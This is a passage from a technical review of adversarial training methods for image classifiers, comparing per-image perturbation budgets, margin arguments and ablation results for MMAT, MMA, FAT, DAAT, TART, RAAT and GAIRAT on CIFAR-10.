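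The largest logit is a rough substitute for the margin. Adding 5 to every logit changes no prediction and no margin, but would put most images in a higher group. An image whose top two logits are 7.0 and 6.9 counts as far, even though the classes almost tie, while one with 1.9 and −3.0 counts as near despite the much larger gap. The thresholds of 2 and 6 also depend on the scale of the logits, so anyone using a different architecture or dataset should check them against measured margins.

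The MMAT paper is not quite clear about which network sorts the images. According to the text, the network in training sorts them again in every epoch, but the pseudocode for setting the budgets uses the fixed strategy network. The difference matters most early in training, because an untrained network classifies only about one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly. If the network in training sorts the images, MMAT begins with ordinary training on most of them and attacks more as accuracy improves, whereas if the strategy network sorts them, MMAT attacks most images from the first epoch.

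### The MMAT loss

After choosing the budgets, MMAT runs PGD on each image and computes a *boosted cross-entropy* on the result:

$$L_1 = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\big)$$

The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The second increases with the probability of the strongest wrong class. Suppose the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.30 on an attacked image of a cat. If "dog" has 0.60, the loss is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If the strongest wrong class has only 0.20, the first part is the same but the second falls to 0.22.

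Liang and colleagues call the second part a margin term because it pushes the network to increase its decision margin. The loss therefore pushes margins outwards harder than ordinary cross-entropy does, even though the method is meant to limit them. Only the budgets and the teacher, which is the last part of the method, can restrain them.

The teacher is a network of the same architecture after standard adversarial training at 6/255. Liang and colleagues chose a weaker budget than 8/255 because they expected the boundary to stay closer to that of an ordinarily trained network. The second loss term compares the logits of the teacher, $z^t$, with those of the network in training, $z$, on the unaltered image:

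$$L_2 = \lVert z^t(x) - z(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The total loss is $L_1 + L_2/\lambda$. In the preferred setting, the teacher term's weight $1/\lambda$ is 1/4. For a correctly classified image, the true label affects the loss only through the attacked version, and the network learns from the clean version only by matching the teacher. Matching the teacher's logits probably also keeps the scale of the network's logits steady, which the thresholds of 2 and 6 depend on.

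Training from scratch takes three rounds of adversarial training, one each for the strategy network, the teacher and the final network. HAT needs one round of adversarial training and one of ordinary training. Al-Najjar and colleagues estimate that a robust teacher takes about ten times as much computation to train as an ordinary one.

### Four images through MMAT

The images below are invented. The last two columns show how far an attack could move each image in the direction of its nearest boundary point.

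| Image | Prediction | Largest logit | Margin | MMAT budget | Position under MMAT | Position at a uniform 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 3.1 | none | 0 | unaltered | up to 8/255 further into the wrong region |
| B | Right | 1.4 | 2/255 | 5/255 | 3/255 past the boundary | 6/255 past the boundary |
| C | Right | 4.7 | 9/255 | 10/255 | 1/255 past the boundary | 1/255 short of it |
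| D | Right | 8.2 | 18/255 | 15/255 | 3/255 short of it | 10/255 short of it |

Image A shows a cat, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.25 and "dog" 0.65. MMAT leaves the image unaltered, and the boosted cross-entropy is 1.39 + 1.05 = 2.44. Suppose the network's logits are 2.15 for "cat" and 3.10 for "dog", while the teacher's are 3.00 and 2.50, and the two have the same logits for the other eight classes. The squared differences add up to 1.08, and a quarter of that is 0.27. The total loss is 2.71, and reducing either term moves the network's prediction towards "cat".

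The method targets cases like image B. B's attacked version still crosses the boundary and keeps the label "cat", so training pushes the boundary out, but only far enough to enclose a point 5/255 away instead of 8/255. If the network learns this perfectly and goes no further, B will have a margin of 5/255 and fail a test at 8/255. MMAT trades away this robustness to protect clean accuracy.

If crossing the boundary is harmful, a budget of 10/255 is worse for image C than the uniform budget of 8/255, because image C crosses the boundary only at the larger budget. The same is true of every image in the middle group with a margin between 8/255 and 10/255.

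Image D was already robust at 8/255. The larger attack only makes training harder, because MMAT now trains the network to classify D correctly as far out as 15/255.

### Redistribution, not reduction

MMAT moves attack strength from images near the boundary to images far from it. With the published shares and budgets, the average budget for correctly classified images is

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 15 = 9.5$$

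in steps of 1/255, which is more than the uniform 8. If the network classifies 85% of the training images correctly and the rest get a budget of zero, the average over all images is about 8.1. The attacks are therefore about as strong on average as in standard adversarial training.

Training the far group at 15/255 requires 7/255 of excess margin, relative to the test budget, on nearly a third of the correctly classified images. Liang and colleagues defend this by arguing that training against larger perturbations should help against smaller ones, and that attacked images in the far group almost never cross into areas with images of another class. They object to margin that includes other classes' images, not to all margin above ε.

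Wang and colleagues found that robustness falls greatly when images away from the boundary face much weaker attacks, which supports part of the defence. But their experiment only weakened the attacks, so it can't show whether 15/255 is better than 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) describes another method that gives robust images larger budgets, and contrasts it with methods that keep attacked images on the boundary.

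### What the ablations credit

Liang and colleagues ran an ablation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the first logit threshold and the near group's budget to see how much each matters. The robust accuracies match their PGD-20 results.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2, near budget 5/255 (standard) | 85.32% | 55.58% |
| Threshold 3 | 86.36% | 53.77% |
| Threshold 4 | 87.71% | 52.13% |
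| Near budget 3/255 | 85.15% | 55.16% |
| Near budget 7/255 | 84.77% | 55.69% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 moves images whose largest logit is between 2 and 4 into the near group and halves their budget from 10/255 to 5/255. Clean accuracy rose by 2.39 points and robust accuracy fell by 3.45 points. If the smaller budget had removed only excess margin, robust accuracy would not have fallen. The threshold controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, as the weight in TRADES does.

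The near group's budget had much less effect. Reducing it from 7/255 to 5/255 raised clean accuracy by 0.55 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.11 points, while reducing it again to 3/255 lowered both. These figures only partly support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that a smaller budget favours clean accuracy over robustness. Under the uniform-budget argument, attack strength on images near the boundary should matter most for clean accuracy, yet here it changed clean accuracy by only about half a point. The figures come from single runs, and for each run the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, so differences this small could easily be chance.

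Two further experiments changed how MMAT assigns budgets. The first ranked all images together, whether or not the network classified them correctly, so it also attacked misclassified images. Both accuracies fell, which supports not attacking those images. The second attacked only correctly classified images but gave them all the same budget. Robustness fell, so the graded budgets improve it.

That gain probably comes from the larger budgets rather than the smaller one. Raising the near budget from 3/255 to 7/255 changed robust accuracy by only half a point, so raising it to 8/255 would probably do little. A uniform budget of 8/255 also lowers the middle group's budget from 10/255 and the far group's from 15/255. If this reading is right, the graded budgets work mainly by requiring more margin around images that already have plenty, which is the opposite of removing excess.

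Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robustness throughout training, and generating the attacks with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of cross-entropy did too. These changes affect how hard training pushes on the attacked images, so they are weak evidence about where the boundary should stop.

The teacher affected clean accuracy more directly. As the teacher's weight increased, clean accuracy tended to rise and robustness tended to fall, most clearly at a weight of 1. Liang and colleagues found that weights of 1/4 and 1/8 kept both accuracies high. When they tried four different teachers at a weight of 1/4, the more robust teachers with lower clean accuracy produced students that were also more robust and less accurate on clean data. Some of MMAT's clean accuracy therefore comes from a teacher that faced weaker attacks.

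Distillation can raise clean accuracy without graded budgets or helper examples. Al-Najjar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to match an ordinary teacher's logits on both clean and attacked images, using a uniform budget of 8/255 and no true labels. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than in their HAT runs. Their loss has no term that limits the margin beyond ε. A method can therefore improve on TRADES without aiming to remove excess margin, so higher clean and robust accuracy is weak evidence that a method has removed it.

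Liang and colleagues don't report ablations that vary the middle and far budgets or the second threshold. The most informative tests of the budgets would be two further runs. The first, with budgets of 5/255 for near images and 8/255 for middle and far ones, would show whether weaker attacks on near images help by themselves. The second, with budgets of 8/255, 10/255 and 15/255 for near, middle and far images, would show whether stronger attacks on the middle and far images help by themselves. Both runs would need to keep the teacher, the boosted loss and the zero budget for misclassified images.

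### The margin histograms

To check that MMAT produces moderate margins, Liang and colleagues took 10,000 random training images and plotted their distances to the boundary in several networks. At every distance, MMAT's image count was in the middle of the range. TRADES had the fewest images with small margins and the most with large ones.

The comparison with standard adversarial training supports the excess-margin explanation less. MMAT had clearly fewer images with small margins and more with large margins than standard adversarial training did. Liang and colleagues believe this is why MMAT improved accuracy by 1.82 points on clean images and 0.82 points under AutoAttack. But if excess margin were the main cause of lost accuracy, a network with more large margins should have lower clean accuracy. MMAT's margins are moderate only compared with those of methods such as TRADES.

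The excess-margin explanation could still be right if MMAT's additional margin lies in empty space, or if its margins shrank in other adversarial directions. The histograms aren't enough to check either possibility, because they show only the distance from each training image to the nearest boundary DeepFool found. Training images can have larger margins than new ones, and MMAT targets excess directional margin, but the histograms don't separate margins by direction. Measuring the distance to the boundary along the same attack directions in both networks, on test images, would show whether MMAT reduces the margins it was designed to reduce.

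## Giving each training image its own perturbation budget

MMAT gives every image in a group the same budget, and its robustness probably comes from the large budgets it gives images far from the boundary. Other methods choose a budget for each image separately. Most of them avoid perturbing an image far past the boundary, but they differ in how they treat images that start far from it.

### Attacking each image as far as the boundary

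Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) uses an image's current margin as its budget. Ding and colleagues, who introduced it in *MMA Training*, wanted to enlarge every margin up to a cap, $d_{\max}$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - R(x_i)\} \; + \; \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)$$

Here $S^+$ contains the correctly classified images, $S^-$ contains the misclassified ones, and β weights the ordinary loss on $S^-$. Once an image's margin $R(x_i)$ reaches the cap, its term is zero and no longer pushes the boundary outwards, whereas standard adversarial training has no such cutoff.

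The margin is hard to maximise directly, but Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases it, provided the step is a suitable size. Training therefore works like this:

1. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with the budget stored from the previous epoch.
2. Search along the line through the image and its attacked version for the point where the predicted class changes.
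3. Store the distance to that point as the image's next budget.
4. If the distance is below $d_{\max}$, train on the boundary point with the original label.
5. Train on the unaltered versions of all images, including the misclassified ones.

The unaltered versions of correctly classified images have half the weight of the boundary points. Without the unaltered versions, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

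A fixed budget can fail to enlarge the smallest margins. Suppose an image's margin is 3/255 and ε is 8/255. Standard adversarial training lowers the loss at 8/255, well beyond the decision boundary, but the boundary may stay at 3/255 or even move closer to the image. Ding and colleagues proved that a fixed-budget update raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger.

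They checked this by tracking 500 CIFAR-10 training images under the ℓ2 norm. After standard adversarial training at a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, while others had margins above 2.5. With MMA and a cap of 3.0, only 20.4% had margins below 0.05. The budget of 2.5 is five times the usual 0.5, so fewer images may get stuck with such small margins at the usual budget.

The ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 show how the cap affects accuracy:

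| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

Lowering the cap from 32/255 to 12/255 raises clean accuracy by 4.23 points and reduces robustness at 8/255 by 3.76 points. The cap therefore controls the same trade-off as the weight in TRADES, but TRADES is much more robust at 8/255 for similar clean accuracy.

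MMA with a cap of 20/255 beats standard adversarial training at 8/255 on every reported measure. It has more images with margins above 16/255 yet higher clean accuracy, so large margins alone can't explain the loss of clean accuracy. These tests used PGD attacks, some transferred from other networks, and MMA does much worse under AutoAttack.

### Stopping soon after the label flips

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) keeps the usual perturbation ball but doesn't use the worst point in it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead look for the misclassified point with the lowest loss:

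$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x', y) - \min_k L(x', k) \ge \rho$$

The constraint requires the loss for the true class to exceed the loss for some wrong class by at least ρ. If no point satisfies it, FAT uses the strongest attack it can find.

FAT approximates this by stopping PGD early. The attack runs until the network misclassifies the image, then takes τ further steps. It never takes more than K steps in total, so setting τ = K gives standard adversarial training. Suppose the boundary is 3/255 away in the direction of the attack and each step is 2/255. With τ = 0, the attack stops after two steps, at 4/255, whereas a standard ten-step attack would continue to 8/255. Also with τ = 0, an image the network already misclassifies stays unaltered.

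Zhang, Xu and colleagues justify the early stop with an upper bound on robust error. A single misclassified point in the ball makes the image count as an error, so a point with a higher loss doesn't increase the robust error.

They tested several values of τ on CIFAR-10 with a small network and ResNet-18. Beyond τ = 2, robust accuracy stopped improving while clean accuracy kept falling. Early stopping also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when the network is easy to fool.

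With WRN-32-10, FAT reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under PGD-20, compared with published figures of 87.30% and 45.80% for standard adversarial training. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255, FAT's accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 rose to 49.86% and its clean accuracy fell to 87.00%. In a similar experiment with ResNet-18, standard adversarial training broke down at budgets above about 0.06, or 15/255. FAT can use a larger budget because only images that resist the attack receive the full amount.

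As with MMAT, stronger attacks on images far from the boundary improved robustness. FAT protects clean accuracy near the boundary, but at 16/255 it also trains the model to give many images 8/255 more margin than the test requires.

### A ball that shrinks and grows

FAT judges when to stop by the predictions of the network in training. Yang and Xu (2022), in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, suspected that such a network overfits to adversarial examples and misplaces the boundary. Their method, data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT), adds a second classifier that trains only on clean images. This *calibration network* estimates how far each attacked image has moved into another class:

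$$s_i = \max_k p_k(x_i') - p_{y_i}(x_i'), \qquad \varepsilon_i^{\text{next}} = \min\left\{\varepsilon,\; \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i\right\}$$

The probabilities $p$ come from the calibration network. In the preferred setting, its logits are divided by 2 to make it less confident. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and an image's budget is 8/255. If the calibration network gives the attacked image a probability of 0.3 for "cat", the correct class, and 0.7 for "dog", then $s_i$ is 0.4 and the next budget is 4/255. If the weaker attack then reduces $s_i$ to 0.1, the budget returns to 8/255.

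The calibration network is not fully independent of the main network, because the two share a feature extractor. In the objective as printed, only adversarial examples train that extractor. Clean images train only the layers that the calibration network adds on top, so the calibration network's decision boundary can differ from that of an ordinarily trained network.

Yang and Xu start with ρ = 0.05, then raise it to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90. The attacks therefore become stronger late in training. They compared DAAT with FAT and standard adversarial training on ResNet-18:

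| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.66% | 43.66% | 92.74% | 51.09% |
| FAT | 88.26% | 43.28% | 93.53% | 50.63% |
| DAAT | 88.31% | 44.32% | 93.82% | 52.33% |

Both methods gain about 3.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lose almost no robustness. DAAT beats FAT by about one point under AutoAttack.

Training on weaker attacks usually raises clean accuracy, so Yang and Xu also trained networks with uniform budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Lower budgets gave higher clean accuracy and less robustness. A version of DAAT that chose among these budgets for each image, or left it unattacked, kept its robustness high and slightly improved clean accuracy. This suggests the choice of images matters, though Yang and Xu measured robustness in this comparison using the single-step fast gradient sign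 method.

They also allowed budgets up to 10/255 for images that can withstand them. This again produced a large gain in robustness, raising accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.89% to 51.72%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%.

They also found that almost all of FAT's adversarial examples lay on the surface of the ball, at an ℓ∞ distance of ε, despite the early stopping. This is to be expected if the attack starts from a random point in the ball, because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest of the 3,072 changes to the image, and at least one random change will almost certainly be close to ε before the first step. The histogram of these distances is therefore weak evidence of how far FAT moves an image towards the boundary.

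Yang and Xu say accuracy falls partly because a ball may contain clean images of other classes. That can't be the reason on CIFAR-10, where the closest training images with different labels are 54/255 apart. The loss in their theoretical example also has a different cause. Two classes form elongated clouds, and adversarial training turns the boundary until it is perpendicular to the line between their centres. Clean accuracy falls because the boundary has the wrong angle, while its distance from each centre along that line doesn't change.

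### Choosing images by the direction of the attack

TART, the tangent-space method of Yi and colleagues, uses the geometry of the image data rather than the distance to the boundary. Yi and colleagues assume that natural images lie close to a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. Small movements along this surface, in its *tangent space*, give other natural-looking images, while movements at right angles to it, in the *normal* directions, give less natural ones. They argue that training on perturbations with large normal components distorts the boundary.

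Nobody knows the true surface for photographs, so TART estimates it before training:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it.
2. For each training image, vary one of these numbers at a time and reconstruct the resulting images.
3. Find the main direction in which each set of reconstructions varies. Together, these directions span the estimated tangent space.

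During training, TART attacks every image at 8/255 and measures the length of the part of each perturbation that lies in the tangent space, $\mathrm{TC}_i$. The budget then follows a median rule within each batch:

$$\varepsilon_i = \begin{cases} 8/255 & \text{if } \mathrm{TC}_i \ge \text{the batch median} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TART trains on half of the images with their adversarial perturbation and on the other half without it. Because every budget is either zero or the maximum, it never needs a second attack.

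Storing the tangent spaces in advance keeps the training time to 1.24 times that of standard adversarial training. It also rules out random crops and flips, since these would move an image away from its stored tangent space. Yi and colleagues trained the baselines without them too, which is probably one reason for their low robustness. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10, TART raised clean accuracy from 81.53% to 83.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.89% to 36.58%. On TinyImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 49.94% to 53.19%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.34% to 25.11%.

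Unlike standard adversarial training, TART leaves half the images unattacked and uses the tangent space to choose them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Yi and colleagues placed artificial data points on a hemisphere, where they could calculate the tangent space exactly, and compared TART with a reversed version that attacked the points with the smallest tangential components. With 100 dimensions, four classes and ε = 0.03, TART reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, against 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version. TART also had higher averages in every other setting, so the direction of the perturbation mattered on this artificial data.

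The theoretical argument is weaker. Yi and colleagues bound the difference between clean and adversarial error by four times the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attacked images, which measures how little the two overlap. If clean images lie exactly on a thin surface, any component of the perturbation perpendicular to the surface moves an image off it, so the distance is 1, its maximum, however small that component is. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

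TART is also hard to reconcile with the excess-margin explanation. Excess margin causes errors only where it covers images of another class, and many directions normal to the surface lead into space without natural images. A perturbation along the surface seems more likely to lead towards another class, but TART keeps those perturbations. The toy problem is an exception, because its two classes lie on separate surfaces and a normal direction leads from one to the other.

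### Weakening the attack on boundary samples alone

MMA, FAT and DAAT change the budgets of many images at once, which makes it hard to tell which changes help. In their boundary-sample experiment, Wang and colleagues weakened the attacks on one group of images at a time. Robustness hardly changed when they weakened attacks on the boundary samples, but it fell greatly when they did so for all the other correctly classified images. As in MMA, they left misclassified images unperturbed. They also varied the threshold that separates the groups, which was 0.8/255 in the main runs, and found that a well-chosen value improved both accuracies.

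They conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary samples contain few patterns that a network can learn and apply to new images. This experiment supports weakening attacks on such images, as MMA, FAT and MMAT all do.

However, the group near the boundary is probably much smaller than the other. Ding and colleagues found that standard adversarial training at 8/255 left about 17% of test images with margins of at most 4/255. If those margins are evenly spread, only about 3.5% of images are within 0.8/255 of the boundary. The share may be larger early in training, but changing the attacks on so few images might have little effect wherever they lie. Weakening the attacks on all the other images removes nearly all of the adversarial training. A fairer comparison would weaken the attacks on a random sample of those other images, equal in number to the images near the boundary.

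### Robust alignment adversarial training

Wang and colleagues turned this result into a training method called RAAT. For each image, it runs a weak attack at 0.8/255, giving $x''$, and a full attack at 8/255, giving $x'$. The main part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{main}} = \begin{cases} L(x'', y) & \text{if } x'' \text{ fools the network} \\ L(x', y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula also gives the weak attack to nearly every image that the network already misclassifies, since the weak attack rarely corrects a mistake. Part of any benefit may therefore come from images that aren't boundary samples. In the MMAT ablations, leaving misclassified images unattacked improved both accuracies.

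The other part is an interpolation term. RAAT makes two random crops or flips of the same image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked versions and compares the prediction for the blend with a blend of the clean predictions:

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big( f\big(b\,x_1' + (1-b)\,x_2'\big) \;\Big\|\; b\,f(x_1) + (1-b)\,f(x_2) \Big)$$

Here $f$ gives probabilities, $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. RAAT adds this term for correctly classified images, with a weight of 1.

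Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean version and 0.7 on the other. With $b$ = 0.5, the target for the blended attack is 0.8. If there are only two classes and the network gives the blend 0.6, the penalty is about 0.024. Cross-entropy would add 0.51 and keep pushing the probability towards 1, whereas the interpolation term pushes it only as far as 0.8.

The term is meant to make the network's response change steadily as the perturbation grows, while the predicted class stays the same. Wang and colleagues call this *robust alignment* and require it of every hidden layer as well as the output. According to their theorem, for small perturbations the term penalises second and higher derivatives of the network's output. A linear function therefore incurs no penalty, however steep it is. The term discourages an overly complicated decision boundary but doesn't directly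 limit the boundary's distance from an image.

On CIFAR-10, RAAT gave these averages over three runs. Cons-AT, an earlier method, attacks two versions of each image at full strength and penalises differences between the resulting predictions.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
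| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

With ResNet-18, RAAT improves on standard adversarial training by 0.77 points in clean accuracy and 1.20 points under AutoAttack. Cons-AT achieves most of that gain without changing the budgets, and its remaining gap to RAAT is about as large as the variation between runs. On the larger network, RAAT adds 0.80 points of robustness and almost no clean accuracy, while Cons-AT does slightly worse than standard adversarial training.

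Wang and colleagues also tested each part of RAAT separately on CIFAR-10. The interpolation term and the weaker attacks on boundary samples each improved both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RAAT had 58.53% clean accuracy and 25.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with published figures of 59.19% and 23.75% for HAT on the same architecture.

Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a recent method that averages the network's parameters over the course of training, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%.

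### Giving vulnerable images more weight

The opposite advice is to concentrate training on the images that are easiest to attack. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which attacks every image at the full budget but changes how much each one counts in the loss. It estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps before the network misclassifies it. With at most K steps, the weight is

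$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

which GAIRAT then rescales within each batch. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.98 after three steps, 0.50 after five and 0.02 after seven. An image that survives all ten steps has a weight of less than 0.0001 and hardly affects training.

This rule is motivated by networks' limited capacity. Even large networks could hardly fit all their adversarial training examples within 100 epochs, and at a perturbation budget of 16/255 they had trouble fitting the clean images too. As training progresses, more images become safe from attack. On this argument, weighting all images equally would use up capacity that the network needs for images near the decision boundary.

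GAIRAT also removes a source of excess margin by giving almost no weight to the cross-entropy loss on images that already withstand the attack. But Wang and colleagues found that full-strength attacks on these images are essential to robustness, so this part of GAIRAT is risky.

An independent test supports that concern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) retrained GAIRAT with the public code on CIFAR-10 images alone. It then applied a stronger version of PGD, with 40 steps from each of five random starts, and found GAIRAT more vulnerable than standard adversarial training. Running ordinary PGD for more steps made little difference, which is a sign of *gradient masking*, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them. GAIRAT's results under ordinary PGD therefore overstated its robustness.

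MAIL, a method from 2021, also gives vulnerable images more weight. Wang and colleagues explain that its designers considered existing measures of closeness unreliable and replaced them with three measures based on predicted probabilities. Counting PGD steps is coarse, since it gives only whole numbers and depends on the step size. But a better measure doesn't remove the objection to the weighting, and MAIL also does poorly under AutoAttack.

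### What happens without the hard images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the value of difficult images by removing them. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified each one during training when it was not attacked. They then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images and trained WRN-28-10 on the rest. They measured robustness with A³, an attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

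| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hardest fifth of the dataset improves clean accuracy but lowers robustness. The easiest fifth improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy only negligibly. This experiment is evidence against GAIRAT's reasoning, which implies that hard images should contribute most to robustness.

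Further tests suggest that adversarial training can only memorise these images. The network's robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images approached 100% when Lee and colleagues included them in training, but was about 0% when they were left out. On the 5,000 easiest, robust accuracy was substantial even when the network was not trained on them.

They also trained networks on 10,000 hard images alone. Ordinary training reached 77.60% test accuracy, almost as high as the 78.46% from the same number of easy images. Adversarial training on the hard images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% for adversarial training on the easy images. The robust accuracy from the hard images is worse than guessing among ten classes.

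The effect of memorisation was also visible after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, when robust accuracy rose on the hard training images and fell on test images. At larger attack budgets, both changes were larger and removing hard images helped more. Hard images are therefore a likely cause of robust overfitting.

Because removing these images costs clean accuracy, Lee and colleagues keep them and make their labels less certain. An image whose difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is $S_i$ has a target probability for its correct class of

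$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1 - \lambda) S_i$$

with the remainder spread evenly over the other classes. If λ is 0.8, the hardest image has a target of 0.8, an image of middling difficulty 0.9, and the easiest 1. Added to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this method reached 87.13% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy. It therefore gained 2.23 points of robustness and lost almost no clean accuracy. Applying the same average amount of smoothing to every image gave only 51.99% robust accuracy, so most of the gain came from matching the smoothing to difficulty.

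### Whether the definitions explain the disagreement

The groups of images in these experiments overlap. For Wang and colleagues, a boundary sample is an image that the current network classifies correctly but that an attack at 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. For Lee and colleagues, a hard image is one that the network often misclassified during training. GAIRAT's most heavily weighted group includes both kinds. Lee and colleagues also use a second definition in their first theorem, which treats an image as hard when it lies close to the decision boundary.

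Assume a PGD step size of 2/255, no random start, and margins measured along the direction of the attack. The methods then treat three kinds of image as follows:

| Method | Margin of 0.5/255 | Margin of 12/255 | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 0.5/255 | 12/255 | unaltered |
| FAT, τ = 0 | 2/255 | 8/255 | unaltered |
| RAAT | 0.8/255 | 8/255 | 0.8/255 |
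| GAIRAT | 8/255, high weight | 8/255, almost no weight | 8/255, high weight |

DAAT's budgets depend on the calibration network, and TART's on the direction of the perturbation, so the margin alone doesn't determine either.

The definitions explain an apparent conflict over clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues improved it by weakening attacks on boundary samples, while Lee and colleagues lowered it by removing hard images. Weakening the attack keeps the image in training, whereas removing the image also discards whatever the model could learn from its clean version. Both results are consistent with keeping difficult images in training without requiring full robustness around them.

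Wang and colleagues found that attacks on boundary samples add little robustness, and Lee and colleagues found that hard images reduce it. GAIRAT conflicts with both findings because it gives these two groups the most weight and nearly ignores the images on which robustness depends. Since its apparent advantage disappeared under a stronger attack, the evidence favours weaker training on difficult images.

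It is less clear that per-image budgets remove excess margin. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the excess comes from memorisation, in which the decision boundary bends around individual training images, and Wang and colleagues also attribute it to a complicated boundary. MMAT, FAT and DAAT all produced more robust models when images far from the boundary had budgets above 8/255, which adds excess margin by design.

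An experiment could separate these explanations by grouping correctly classified training images by their current margin and how often the network had misclassified them, then weakening the attacks on equally large samples from each group. If excess margin is the problem, clean accuracy should improve most when attacks are weakened on images close to the boundary, whatever their history. If memorisation is the problem, the largest improvement should come from images with a history of errors, whatever their current margin.

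## Changing what is asked of the model inside the perturbation ball

Some methods keep the budget at 8/255 for every image but change the output the network should give inside the perturbation ball. Standard adversarial training trains the network to predict the original class with as much confidence as possible everywhere in the ball. The alternatives train it to give an output that changes steadily, to copy another network's output, or to assign attacked images to a separate class.

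### Fooled networks change their output less

Wang and Liu began by measuring how much an attack changes a network's logits. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they took the mean squared difference between the logits on the clean image and those on the altered one. They then averaged separately over the altered images that the network classified correctly and those that it misclassified. They did this for three ResNet-18 networks:

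| Training images | Alteration at test time | Larger logit change on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Random noise up to 8/255 | Misclassified images |
| With random noise | Random noise up to 8/255 | Misclassified images, by less |
| Attacked with PGD | PGD-20 at 8/255 | Correctly classified images |

The same reversal appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with other architectures.

Adversarial training pushes the network to give the same output on an image and its attacked version. These two outputs were closer for the images the network failed to defend than for those it defended, and Wang and Liu conclude that the network had over-learned the images it failed on. They argue that the network treats the perturbation as noise, so its output hardly changes on the way to the boundary, and training gets little information about where the boundary should be. The boundary then settles too close to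 these images and further from others, and this unevenness makes the boundary more complicated.

A simpler explanation is that the network was less certain about these images from the start. Suppose an attack changes the logits for "cat" and "dog" from 4 and −4 to 2 and −2. The mean squared change is 4, and the network still predicts "cat". On a second photograph, the logits go from 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5 and 0.5. The mean squared change is only 1, but the prediction changes to "dog". A small change is enough to reverse a small lead, whether or not the network has over-learned the image.

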